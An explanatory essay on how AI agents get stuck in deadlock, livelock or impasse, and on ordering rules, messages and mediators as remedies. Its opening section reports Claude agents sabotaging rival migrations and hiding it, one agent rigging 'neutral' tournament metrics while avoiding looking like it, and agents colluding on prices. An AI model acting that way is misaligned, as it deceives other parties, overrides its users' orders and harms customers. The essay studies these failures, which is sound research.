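# Mediation and communication as ways to break deadlock among AI agents

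## What it means for AI agents to be stuck, and what a mediator is

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by reading files, running tools, sending messages and deciding what to do next. Organisations increasingly let several agents work on one codebase, in one market or on one set of machines. If those agents want different things, or want the same thing but haven't agreed who goes first, they can block one another, undo one another's work or repeat the same exchange without making progress. Researchers in computer science, game theory and negotiation have each studied versions of this problem, and they propose two broad kinds of remedy. The agents can follow rules and exchange messages among themselves, or they can turn to a mediator, a third party with no stake in the task. The mediator works out what each agent wants,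 then advises the agents, proposes a settlement or acts for those that let it.

### Three agents and one backend

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a recent case. Anthropic's researchers started three instances of one of the company's Claude models, each on its own virtual machine, and told one to migrate a Python backend (the server side of an application) to Rust, another to migrate the same backend to Go, and the third to migrate it to TypeScript. The backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and none of the instances knew at the outset that the others existed. Each episode ran for four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for every model they tested.

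All the models quickly took the others' interference for deliberate obstruction. They began to sabotage the rival migrations and protect their own, in what the researchers call a "turf war". The sabotage grew more aggressive, and some agents disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four classes. A run ended by force when one agent shut the others out, and by passivity when all but one gave up and refused to continue. It ended in a truce when all three agreed to a resolution, by standing down or otherwise. The rest counted as not settled. Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time, reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

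The 98% figure is impressive, but it measures only how runs ended, so it doesn't show that better models will outgrow the problem. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. On a live system, the harm would already have happened. Every run also set a model against copies of itself, and it is hard to know whether that made peace more or less likely. Copies that reason alike may find a truce easily, or they may all escalate at once. When the same researchers had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and turned on each other at the same moment. Agents from different developers, working for different people, would be a harder test.

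Agents can also end up in a conflict like this without contradictory orders. In the system card for Mythos 5 (the document that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic reports one "multiagent turf war" from its internal monitoring, among agents that a faulty set-up had placed in the same workspace.

In many of the truces, the agents realised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and bore them no ill will. They apologised in notes left with the code, cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes, though, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves by proposing and running a tournament in which the best-performing version of the application would win the codebase.

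The Rust agent expected to win a performance contest, though such a contest sounds fair. It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably still favour Rust. Its reasoning described the plan as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and dropped the instructions their users had given them.

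Anthropic did not include a mediator or any other neutral party in this experiment, so nobody knows what one would have achieved. The runs do suggest where one might have been useful. A third party could have told the agents early on that other agents were present and following instructions. It could also have chosen the criteria for the tournament. Speed is a reasonable test of a backend, but so are ease of maintenance and the skills of the people who will maintain it, and an agent that has to deliver Rust is a poor judge of how much each should count. A third party could also have asked how much each user cared about the programming language, which the tournament did not consider.

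In other conflicts, the agents miss a solution that would have given every side everything it asked for. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases. In one example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order. Each developer's agent rewrites the same line of code. Both versions work alone but conflict when combined, although a single line could do both jobs. The benchmark contains 85 pairs of tasks that conflict in this way, and the researchers checked that every pair has a joint solution. When one agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received both requests, it satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, did so in 16%.

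That gap of 46 percentage points roughly measures what is lost when nobody sees both sides, but it probably overstates what a mediator could recover. The single agent wrote all the code itself, whereas a mediator would have to rely on the two agents to carry out its suggestions. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents able to talk to each other sometimes agreed on a design and then failed to follow it.

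### Deadlock, livelock and impasse

Agents can be stuck in different ways, each with its own name. The distinctions matter because fixing one problem can cause another.

In a deadlock every agent waits for another to move, so none moves. Suppose one coding agent has locked the database file and needs the login file to finish its job, while a second agent has locked the login file and needs the database file. Neither will release its lock until it finishes, so neither can finish. *DPBench* (2026), a test of how language-model agents share scarce resources, uses "deadlock" in this strict sense, where several agents claim resources at once and end up waiting for each other in a circle that does not resolve. Many writers also use the word loosely for any kind of stuckness, which is harmless when the kind doesn't matter.

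In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no net progress, often because they undo or repeat one another's steps. Anthropic describes an example on its engineering blog. A group of Claude agents worked well when each had a different small open-source program to get compiling. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. The unsettled runs of the migration experiment are also examples of livelock. One Mythos Preview agent foresaw "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the version of the software that real users depend on).

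A deadlock can easily become a livelock. In the locked-files example, this happens if both coding agents drop their locks, wait a second and try again at the same time.

An impasse occurs in a negotiation when no party will change its offer, although talks have not formally ended. For example, suppose a seller's agent would accept any price above 80 and a buyer's agent would pay up to 100. The seller's agent asks for 95, the buyer's agent offers 85, and each keeps repeating its figure. Any price between 80 and 100 would leave both sides better off than no sale, but each agent's limit is hidden from the other, and each is waiting for the other to give way.

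Detecting that a group is stuck is a problem in its own right, because an alarm that only checks whether agents are busy would catch the two with the locked files but miss the kernel agents and the hagglers. A conflict can also end without being resolved. When a migration run finished in passivity, the agents were no longer stuck, since one of them was free to complete its work, but two of the three users still got nothing they had asked for.

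### The conflict as a game

Game theory describes these situations using payoffs, numbers that express how much each agent values each outcome. A simplified version of the migration has two agents and invented payoffs. Agent A has orders to use Rust, and agent B has orders to use Go. Each agent values a working backend at 3 in its own language and at 1 in the other's. If they build in different languages, they wreck each other's work and both get 0. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

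| | B builds in Rust | B builds in Go |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds in Rust** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A builds in Go** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. If B is certain to build in Go, A's best response is also Go, because 1 is more than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both cells where the languages match are Nash equilibria. In the top left cell, B would prefer Go, but if it switched while A stayed with Rust, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

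In a third equilibrium, each agent picks at random, insisting on its own language three times out of four. Neither can then do better by changing its odds. If B builds in Rust a quarter of the time, A averages 3 × ¼ = 0.75 from Rust and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from Go. The two agents clash in ten cases out of sixteen, and each averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by always giving way to a rival that always insists. So agents can be stuck most of the time even when each is responding as well as it can to the other.

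A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from a clash to either matching cell is a Pareto improvement, but moving from Rust for both to Go for both is not, since A's payoff would drop from 3 to 1. The agents can therefore agree that clashing is bad and still disagree about which language to use. Giving way doesn't help if both do it at the same moment, because A then builds in Go, B builds in Rust, and each still gets 0.

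The disagreement point is what each agent gets if they reach no settlement. In the table it is 0 for each, and in the haggling example it is no sale. It determines how much an agent can gain by talking. Suppose A discovers that it can shut B out and finish the job in Rust. The disagreement point is then 3 for A and 1 for B, as in the top left cell, and no settlement in the table gives A more. On this reading, a mediator can help most before any agent has found a way to impose its preferred outcome.

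The analysis also depends on whether the payoffs are right. Suppose B treats its orders as "Go or nothing". Its payoff from a working Rust backend is then 0 instead of 1, and it has no reason to give way. An outside observer can't tell an agent that truly cares about nothing else from one that is holding out for a better deal. B's user may also value a Rust backend differently than B does. Anthropic points out that a request like "buy me new shoes" carries unstated conditions about size and budget, and that agents may take such orders too literally. A mediator therefore needs an objective model, meaning an estimate of how much each agent values each possible outcome. A good model would reflect what the user wanted from the order as well as its literal wording.

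A Pareto improvement covers only the parties whose payoffs appear in the table, so an agreement among agents is good only if it is also acceptable to the people outside it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This was a Pareto improvement for the sellers, but customers, had there been any, would have paid higher prices. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses the turf war alongside recent cases in which agents cooperated when they should have acted independently. He argues that developers will have to trade off these two dangers, because training agents to defer more readily to a group may also make them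 more willing to collude.

The textbook two-player game called "Deadlock" is unrelated to being stuck. Each player either cooperates or defects. In a common version, both get 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both do better when both defect than when both cooperate, so a mediator would have nothing to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player also does best to defect, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

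### What a third party may do

When two agents clash, how much a third party can change depends on which of four powers it has: to advise, to propose, to act for agents that delegate to it, and to enforce.

A third party that advises gives the agents information or recommends a move, and each agent then decides for itself. Even a small amount of information can be enough. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different people, includes a demonstration with two coding agents, Alice and Bob. Alice announced that she would fix a security bug, and Bob that he would tidy up some duplicated code. A coordinator noticed that their plans touched two of the same files. Its only contribution was to report the overlap and have each agent state its position. Alice wanted to go first because her fix was urgent, and Bob, asked separately, agreed that his work could wait. This is a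 single example in which both agents ranked the two jobs the same way, so it gives little reason to expect the same from A and B.

A third party proposes when it offers the agents a complete settlement that each can accept or refuse. For example, it might propose that A and B both build in Rust now and that B's user choose the language of the next project. If either agent refuses, they fall back to the disagreement point. The third party needs to know more about both sides to propose a settlement than to point out an overlap, because it has to find terms that each prefers to continuing the dispute.

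An agent can also delegate, which means letting the third party choose its move. If A and B both delegate, the third party picks both moves, so they cannot clash. If only A delegates, B still chooses its own move. Agents can refuse to delegate, so the arrangement has to be attractive enough for them to join.

A mediator, as the word is used here, cannot enforce an outcome, meaning impose it on agents that have not agreed to it. Arbitrators and controllers can. An arbitrator hears a dispute and makes a binding decision, while a controller runs the system and can assign work or stop an agent. In an Anthropic experiment where 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws, a separate agent acted as an arbitrator by making the final decision on whether each reported flaw was real and new. In another test, groups of agents built a computer game, and some groups had a "CEO" whose assignments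 the other agents were told to follow, a role close to a controller's. Having a CEO made little difference, and the games were bad either way.

By this definition, the human whom the Anthropic agents called in at the end of their truces was not necessarily a mediator, because someone in charge of the backend could have just picked a language. When orders truly cannot be reconciled, a decision by someone entitled to make it may be the right answer, and even skilful mediation cannot replace it.

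One reason to use a third party that can't enforce a settlement is that there may be nobody who could. Mediratta and colleagues argue that in a large codebase, a central planner would have to collect requests from thousands of people before any work could start, which would slow everything down and create a single point of failure. When the agents belong to different companies, an outsider with authority over all of them is even harder to imagine. Agents commit to less with a mediator, since they can ignore advice they dislike. But a mediator can do nothing with an agent that prefers the disagreement point to every settlement on offer.

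A mediator is also not always worth the effort. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), which applies language-model agents to running power grids, compares a structured mediator with direct negotiation between the agents in conflict and with a fixed procedure that always resolves the same conflict in the same way. A fixed procedure is predictable, takes little computation, and doesn't require an estimate of what any agent wants. A rule about who goes first would be enough for the two agents with the locked files. It would work less well for Alice and Bob if the rule were "first come, first served" and Bob had announced his plans first, because the security bug would have stayed open while he tidied the code.

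## Why agents get stuck

A rule about who goes first is enough for the locked files, but it would not have settled the dispute over the backend, where each agent was working toward a different result. The cause of a deadlock determines whether a rule, a message or a mediator can help. Deadlocks have at least six causes, and a dispute may have more than one.

### Waiting in a circle

Programs on a shared computer compete for disks, memory and files, and by the 1960s they were regularly blocking one another. In a survey of the problem in 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all hold before a deadlock can occur:

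- Mutual exclusion: only one task at a time can use a resource.
- Hold and wait: a task keeps what it already has while it waits for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource from a task that hasn't finished with it.
- Circular wait: the tasks form a closed chain, in which each holds something that the next one has requested.

The two coding agents with the database file and the login file meet all four conditions. The cars in an example from Coffman and colleagues do too. Traffic flows around a square, and a car blocks each corner. Each car occupies a space that another car needs, and can't leave it until the space ahead is free. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) applies the same conditions to automated vehicles, which compete for sections of path.

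Since a deadlock needs all four conditions, removing any one prevents it. Mutual exclusion is hard to remove, because two agents can safely share a file only while neither is changing it. A task can request everything it needs at once, so that it never holds one resource while waiting for another, but some resources then sit idle for long periods. A task that is refused a resource can release what it holds and ask again later. This works better for a processor, whose state is easy to save, than for a half-edited file. Tasks can also all request resources in the same fixed order. If both coding agents have to lock the database file before the login file, the second agent waits for the database while holding nothing, so no circle of waiting agents can form.

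Releasing and retrying risks a livelock, and some livelocks are hard to spot. The study of mobile robots points out that agents can dodge one another indefinitely without returning to an earlier state, so a monitor that looks for repeated states would miss this kind of livelock.

Language-model agents can also stall without forming a circle in which each waits for the next. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, let coding agents coordinate as equals through a shared file protected by a lock. The agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. In a later account, Cursor reports that the agents didn't understand what holding a lock meant and that more prompting didn't help. Taking locks in a fixed order doesn't help when there is only one lock. A lock that expires automatically would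 at least have been released when an agent forgot to do so. The agents in *DPBench*, which builds on the dining philosophers puzzle, also tended to wait by default instead of forming a circle.

It is therefore worth checking for a circle before imposing an ordering rule. When there is only one of each resource, a simple way to check is to draw an arrow from every resource a task holds to every resource it has requested. If the first three conditions hold, the tasks are deadlocked exactly when the arrows form a circle.

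### Several good outcomes and no way to choose

An ordering rule works well when the agents don't much mind who goes first, but often they do. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two parties whose negotiation agents need a common message format. Agent 1 runs on a powerful model and does best with ordinary language. Agent 2 runs on a weaker model that needs a lot of resources to process language, so it prefers a rigid structured format.

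| | 2 uses language | 2 uses structured format |
|---|---|---|
| **1 uses language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **1 uses structured format** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both matching cells are Nash equilibria, and each is worth 8 in total. If the agents have to choose at the same moment, though, nothing in the table tells them which cell to aim for. As in the game between Rust and Go, there is also a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that agent 2 uses language. Agent 1's average payoffs are then:

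- from language, 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2
- from the structured format, −2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 5*q*

Agent 1 randomises only if these are equal, which gives 12*q* = 5, or *q* = 5/12. The same calculation for agent 2 shows that agent 1 must use language with probability 7/12. Each agent therefore chooses its own favourite with probability 7/12.

The formats fail to match when both agents insist (7/12 × 7/12 = 49/144) or both give way (5/12 × 5/12 = 25/144), which together happens 74/144, or 51%, of the time. Each agent's average payoff is 7 × 5/12 − 2 = 11/12, so the average joint payoff is 11/6, or about 1.8, when 8 was available.

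Increasing the penalty for a mismatch hardly helps. If the penalty were 20 for each agent instead of 2, the mismatch rate would fall only to 50.1%, and each agent would lose about 8 on average. This happens because each agent's odds have to keep the other indifferent between its options, and a larger penalty pushes both agents' odds closer to 50/50.

Language-model agents are unlikely to do this calculation, but they fail to match about as often. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 141 scenarios with this structure. Each model played both sides, and the two copies could not communicate. They chose the same option in 47% of cases. Claude 4.5 Opus matched in 68% of cases and GPT-5 Nano in 23%. GPT-5 Nano's rate is well below the 50% expected from two coin tosses, which suggests that its copies tended to insist at the same time. Newer models have since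 replaced most of the 15, so the exact figures are dated.

The models did better, at 80%, in a separate set of scenarios where the players' preferences didn't conflict, but this was partly because they tended to pick the first option. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in a version that also gave the payoffs as numbers, performance fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

A signal that both agents can see, such as a coin flip, would let them coordinate in the format game. A promise of money can also work. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a scheme in which a third party promises a bonus worth 8 to any agent that uses language when the other does not. Language is then the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, so both use it and the third party never has to pay. The scheme fails if either agent doubts that the third party has the money, and agent 2 might reasonably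 ask why the third party didn't offer the bonus for the structured format instead.

### When the selfish move always pays

A signal does nothing if each agent gains by ignoring it. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two companies bargain over a contract through agents. Each company chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Company 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. The table shows four of the eight combinations.

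| | 2: expensive model, no tool | 2: cheap model with tool |
|---|---|---|
| **1: expensive model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| **1: cheap model** | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Company 1 does better with the cheap model whatever company 2 does, and company 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool whatever company 1 does. So they end up with 3.90 each, although both would prefer the top left cell. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company can reach the better outcome on its own, even though neither is waiting or arguing.

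Promising to buy better models changes nothing, because each company would gain by breaking the promise. The companies need a commitment, such as an enforceable contract, or repeated dealings in which each can punish the other for cheating. But company 1 would gain only 0.01 from moving to the top left cell, so it would lose overall if writing a contract cost it more than that.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider banning the tool. Both companies then choose cheap models, and company 1 gets 4.62 while company 2 gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which also exceeds the 8.14 in the top left cell. But company 2's payoff drops from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would reject the ban. A platform that controls the tools could impose the ban anyway, whereas a mediator would have to compensate company 2.

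Whether language models cooperate depends partly on how a dilemma is presented. In the 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios that Cobben and colleagues wrote, both copies of a model cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish equilibrium choice about 91% of the time. Even adding numbers to the story cut the rate of the best joint outcome by 10.6 points, averaged over this game and Chicken, where the worst result comes when neither side yields. A mediator that lays out a payoff table to help two language-model agents may therefore make them less cooperative.

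### Waiting for the other side to quit

Suppose two agents each want permanent use of the same test machine. The machine is worth 10 to each agent, and each loses 1 for every minute of waiting. The contest, which economists call a war of attrition, ends when one gives up.

At any moment, an agent can quit or keep waiting. Each extra minute costs it 1, and it wins 10 if its rival quits during that minute. If the rival quits at a rate of λ a minute, waiting brings in 10λ a minute on average. The agent is indifferent between quitting and waiting when 10λ = 1, so λ = 0.1. The same is true for the rival, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each quits at a rate of 0.1 a minute. Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) give the general formula, in which each agent's quitting rate is the cost of waiting divided by the value of the prize to the other agent.

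If two agents each quit at a rate of 0.1 per minute, the combined rate is 0.2 per minute and the average wait is 1/0.2 = 5 minutes. Each agent has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is ½ × 10 − 5 × 1 = 0. Together, the agents spend an average of 10 on waiting, which is the full value of the machine. In about one contest in twenty, they are still waiting after 15 minutes. By then each has spent more than it could win, but neither can recover that money, so both face the same choice as at the start. *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information* (Wang, 2022) finds the same expected gain of zero in larger groups with one fewer prize than agents, whenever an equilibrium of this kind exists.

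The machine may also go to the agent that values it less. If it is worth 5 to agent A and 10 to agent B, the formula gives A a quitting rate of 0.1 a minute and B a rate of 0.2, so A wins two-thirds of the time. Levin finds this odd and suggests that A might more realistically drop out at once. That is also an equilibrium, provided that B intends to stay, and it wastes nothing. The agents only need to know which of them should leave, and they could learn this from a visible limit. If both know that A's budget will force it out after 20 minutes, A can expect to lose and does better to leave immediately.

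Abreu and Gul (2000) explain in *Bargaining and Reputation* why agents haggling over shares might not meet in the middle. In their model, two agents divide a surplus of size 1. Each agent has some probability of being obstinate, meaning it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An AI agent could be obstinate because its user told it never to go below a certain figure. Any other agent is rational and would accept less to avoid a long delay, but it can gain by looking obstinate.

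A rational agent that offers a compromise reveals that it is not obstinate. Its opponent, which may still be obstinate or only pretending to be, then has good reason to hold out until the first agent accepts its full demand. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of notes on the model, Levin (2006) compares revealing one's rationality to admitting defeat. Each agent therefore either holds out or gives in completely, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition.

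Suppose each agent demands 60% of the surplus, a deal loses value at 1% a minute, and each agent has a 5% chance of being obstinate. By giving in, agent A gets 0.4. Waiting another minute costs it 1% of that, or 0.004. If B gives in first, A gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. For A to be indifferent, B must concede at a rate of 0.004/0.2 = 0.02 a minute. In general, if the agents demand shares *a* and *b*, and the value of a deal to A shrinks at rate *r*, B concedes at the rate

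*r*(1 − *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The longer B holds out, the more likely it is that B is obstinate. That probability starts at 5% and rises to 17% after an hour and 55% after two hours. After about two and a half hours, every rational agent has conceded. If both agents are still holding out, each knows that the other will never move, and the talks are hopeless. This happens only when both are obstinate, which is once in 400 negotiations. Delay is a more common source of loss. A rational agent can expect 0.4, the same as if it had surrendered at the start, whereas an immediate even split would have given it 0.5. If each agent demanded 80%, the rate of concession would fall to a third of 1% a minute, and the talks would take about 15 hours to become hopeless.

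Abreu and Gul show that if agents have a wide range of demands to choose from, delay disappears as the chance of meeting an obstinate agent shrinks to zero. This result may not apply where many users give their agents hard limits. In a laboratory version of the game, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015, *Bargaining and reputation*) found that people behaved roughly as the model predicts, imitating the obstinate types built into the game.

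Two agents that are haggling can get stuck because neither knows whether the other will ever give way, and neither can safely reveal that it would. A mediator that listened to each in confidence might help with both problems, although each agent also has reason to tell the mediator that it can concede less than it can.

### Sensible play against the wrong opponent

In the format game, both agents know that there are two good outcomes and can't tell which to choose. A different problem arises when each agent is confident about what will happen and they expect different things. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study it with this game:

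| | 2 plays X | 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **1 plays X** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **1 plays Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that maximises the total payoff will aim for X, where the total is 5 rather than 4. An agent that prioritises whoever is worse off will aim for Y, where the lower payoff is 2 rather than 1. An agent that maximises the product of the two payoffs, another common test of fairness, will favour a coin toss between X and Y, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three principles are defensible, but if two companies train their agents on different ones, each agent may work perfectly with copies of itself and get nothing with the other company's agent. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem. The game has several equilibria, and players who prepare for different ones can do very badly.

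Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents and then swapped the partners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents usually cooperated with their new partners. In games with several fair outcomes, cooperation fell a little when the new partners shared a fairness principle and a lot when they did not. In an unequal version of the coin game, some agents mistook an opponent's attempts to be fair for cheating and punished the opponent.

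The researchers then gave each agent a set of principles it would accept, and had it choose again from that set when its partner was following a different principle. Coordination now failed only if the two sets had nothing in common. But a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent, much as in Abreu and Gul's model, because an agent that accepts either of two principles will end up with whichever one its partner insists on. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs, which agents from separate companies usually won't know.

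Agents can fail in this way even if they want exactly the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this miscoordination and distinguishes it from conflict, where the agents' goals differ. It warns that conflict, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems become more capable.

A common way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar teammates is to train it with many partners that each follow one fixed convention. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that such an agent learns to always follow its partner's convention, however poor. They added practice partners that could follow some conventions but not others, so their agent had to find out which ones each partner could follow and steer it towards the best. This agent outperformed those from earlier methods when its partners could follow several conventions. In all these tasks, both players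 received the same reward. If their goals conflicted, a partner might hide what it could do.

Agents can also get stuck because they start from different beliefs about each other. Suppose a supplier's agent threatens to stop deliveries unless a buyer's agent accepts a higher price. The higher price would cost the buyer 3 and a stoppage would cost it 10, so the buyer's agent should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be real. It puts the chance at 20% and refuses. The supplier's agent had expected it to put the chance at 80% and give in, so it had already bound itself to carry out the threat. The deliveries stop, which neither side wanted.

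Both agents reasoned correctly from what they believed. If both had estimated 20%, the supplier would have expected a refusal and had no reason to make the threat. If both had estimated 80%, the buyer would have paid. An agent's prior is what it believes before it sees any evidence, and getting agents to start from the same prior is called the prior selection problem.

These agents lack a shared model of the situation, covering the rules each is playing by and what each believes about the other. A mediator that hears from both sides is well placed to spot where their models differ. Correcting the difference is not always neutral, since in the example, choosing between 20% and 80% decides who pays.

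### No deal that beats walking away

Sometimes agents understand each other perfectly but no deal is acceptable to both. For example, if a buyer's agent can pay at most 100 and the seller's agent has an offer of 105 from someone else, no price suits both.

Negotiation researchers call the set of workable deals the zone of possible agreement. *PieArena* (2026), a test of how language-model agents negotiate, defines it as the outcomes that give every party strictly more than its best alternative and break no party's absolute conditions. "Strictly" matters because a party that gains nothing from a deal may prefer to avoid the effort and risk. The absolute conditions can rule out a deal even when both parties would accept the price. If the buyer offered 110 but insisted on storing data in a country that the seller's user had forbidden, the zone would still be empty.

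When no deal fits within every agent's limits, better communication can't create one. A user has to relax a limit, somebody has to offer something new to trade, or a person with authority has to decide. A mediator might suggest who to ask, but it can't grant the concession itself. It can also save time by advising the agents to stop negotiating.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation benchmark, includes cases in which no deal is possible. Its simulated opponent can walk out from the halfway point, but only if the current offer is worse for it than no deal. It becomes more likely to leave as this shortfall grows and as time runs out. With a shortfall of 0.05 on the benchmark's scale, it has a 5% chance of leaving at the halfway point and an 18% chance in the last round. With a shortfall of 0.15, the chances are 50% and 82%.

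### Matching the cause to what is missing

| Why the agents are stuck | What is missing | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Circular waiting | An order | One sequence for requesting resources |
| Several good outcomes | A signal | Something both agents see that picks one |
| A dominant selfish action | A commitment | A contract or penalty that both can rely on |
| A war of attrition | Information | Knowing who will give way, and on what terms |
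| Different expectations or beliefs | A shared model | One account of the rules and of each other |
| No outcome all prefer to disagreement | Nothing a mediator can supply | New options, changed limits or a decision from above |

The table is easy to use once the cause is known, but an observer normally sees only what the agents do. In a house sale, for example, the seller's agent might ask for $240,000, the buyer's agent might offer $220,000, and both might repeat their figures for ten turns. The seller may be willing to accept $225,000 and the buyer to pay $235,000, the limits used in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of bargaining by language models. In that case both are holding out for a better price, and neither knows the other's limit. But if the seller can't go below $236,000 and the buyer can't go above $230,000, no price suits both and a mediator can't help.

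The offers alone don't show whether agents are bluffing or really can't move. *LLM Rationalis?* measures an agent's rigidity as the share of turns in which it refuses to concede or repeats an earlier offer, and bluffing agents would look as rigid by that measure as agents that can't move. The length of a stand-off can be evidence for either. In Abreu and Gul's model, a long stand-off makes it more likely that the agents really can't move. But an agent that sees no acceptable deal has little reason to stay when waiting leaves it worse off, so one that stays may be bluffing. It may also be hoping that the other side has a better offer in reserve, or it may be a language model that ignores the downside of waiting.

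A mediator could ask each agent in private whether it would accept $230,000, and announce the answers only if both say yes. Two acceptances would end the dispute, but the mediator would learn less from a refusal, because a seller willing to settle for $225,000 might still turn down $230,000 in the hope of getting more.

If the mediator wrongly declares the case hopeless, though, the agents lose a deal worth $10,000 between them, whereas if it wrongly keeps trying, they lose only the cost of another round. At $100 a round, asking again is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 1% chance of producing that deal. Each refusal lowers the chance, and once it falls below 1%, the mediator should hand the matter back to the people the agents work for.

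## Breaking deadlock with ordering rules and messages

Agents can often break a deadlock without a mediator. If they lack only an order in which to act, a rule can supply one, and if they lack a signal or some information, they can try to provide it by talking. How well this works depends mostly on whether they want the same outcome.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers problem began as an exam problem about computers competing for tape drives, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set his students in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each alternates between thinking and eating, and needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five get hungry at once and pick up the fork on their left, no forks remain. Each then waits for the neighbour on the right to put down a fork, so nobody ever eats.

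A fixed order prevents this. The forks are numbered 1 to 5, and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four of them take forks 1, 2, 3 and 4. The fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1, must also start with fork 1, finds it taken and waits empty-handed. Fork 5 is still free, so the philosopher holding fork 4 takes it, eats and puts both down. The philosopher holding fork 3 can then take fork 4, and so on around the table.

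The rule works less well when an agent can't predict what it will need. If an agent holds files 3 and 5 and then discovers it needs file 2, it has to release both and start again. The rule isn't fair either, since a slow philosopher can go hungry forever if a quick neighbour always reaches their shared fork first.

Another solution is to make the agents act differently. The circle forms because all five philosophers do the same thing at the same moment, so it would be enough for one to start with the right fork while the others start with the left. But someone has to choose which one, and identical agents with identical instructions can't do so unless chance makes them act differently, for example through random waits. Suppose the two coding agents that need the same two files release their locks after a clash, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to retry at once or wait a second. Half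 the time, exactly one retries at once, and it gets both files. The chance that they are still stuck halves with every attempt and falls below one in a thousand after ten.

The philosophers could also ask a waiter for permission to pick up forks. The waiter deals with one philosopher at a time, until that philosopher has both forks, and anyone may put forks down without asking. The waiter is the simplest useful third party. It has to know who is asking and who has forks, but it needs no objective model, because it never has to consider what anyone wants beyond two forks. Since the waiter can refuse requests, it is closer to a controller than to a mediator.

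This wastes time, because while one philosopher with permission waits for a neighbour to finish eating, everyone else must wait too, even if their own forks are free. A less strict waiter could let up to four philosophers sit down at once, because four people can hold all five forks only if one of them has two and can therefore eat.

Messages between neighbours can replace a central authority such as the waiter. In a scheme that Chandy and Misra published in 1984, every fork is either clean or dirty, and a hungry philosopher asks the neighbours for any missing forks. A neighbour who isn't eating must clean a dirty fork and hand it over, but may keep a clean one. Eating makes both forks dirty, so those who have just eaten give way to those who haven't. No circle of waiting philosophers can form as long as all the forks start out dirty and each begins with the lower-numbered of the two philosophers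 who share it. The scheme works only if everyone honours the requests.

### Language models at the table

In *DPBench*, five copies of a language model play the dining philosophers. At each step, an agent can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. An agent that ends a step with both forks eats and automatically puts them down. In simultaneous mode, all the agents choose at once, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential mode, they take turns, and each sees the result of the previous move. Episodes last up to 30 steps. By default, the agents can't talk, and their prompt asks them to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share the meals fairly.

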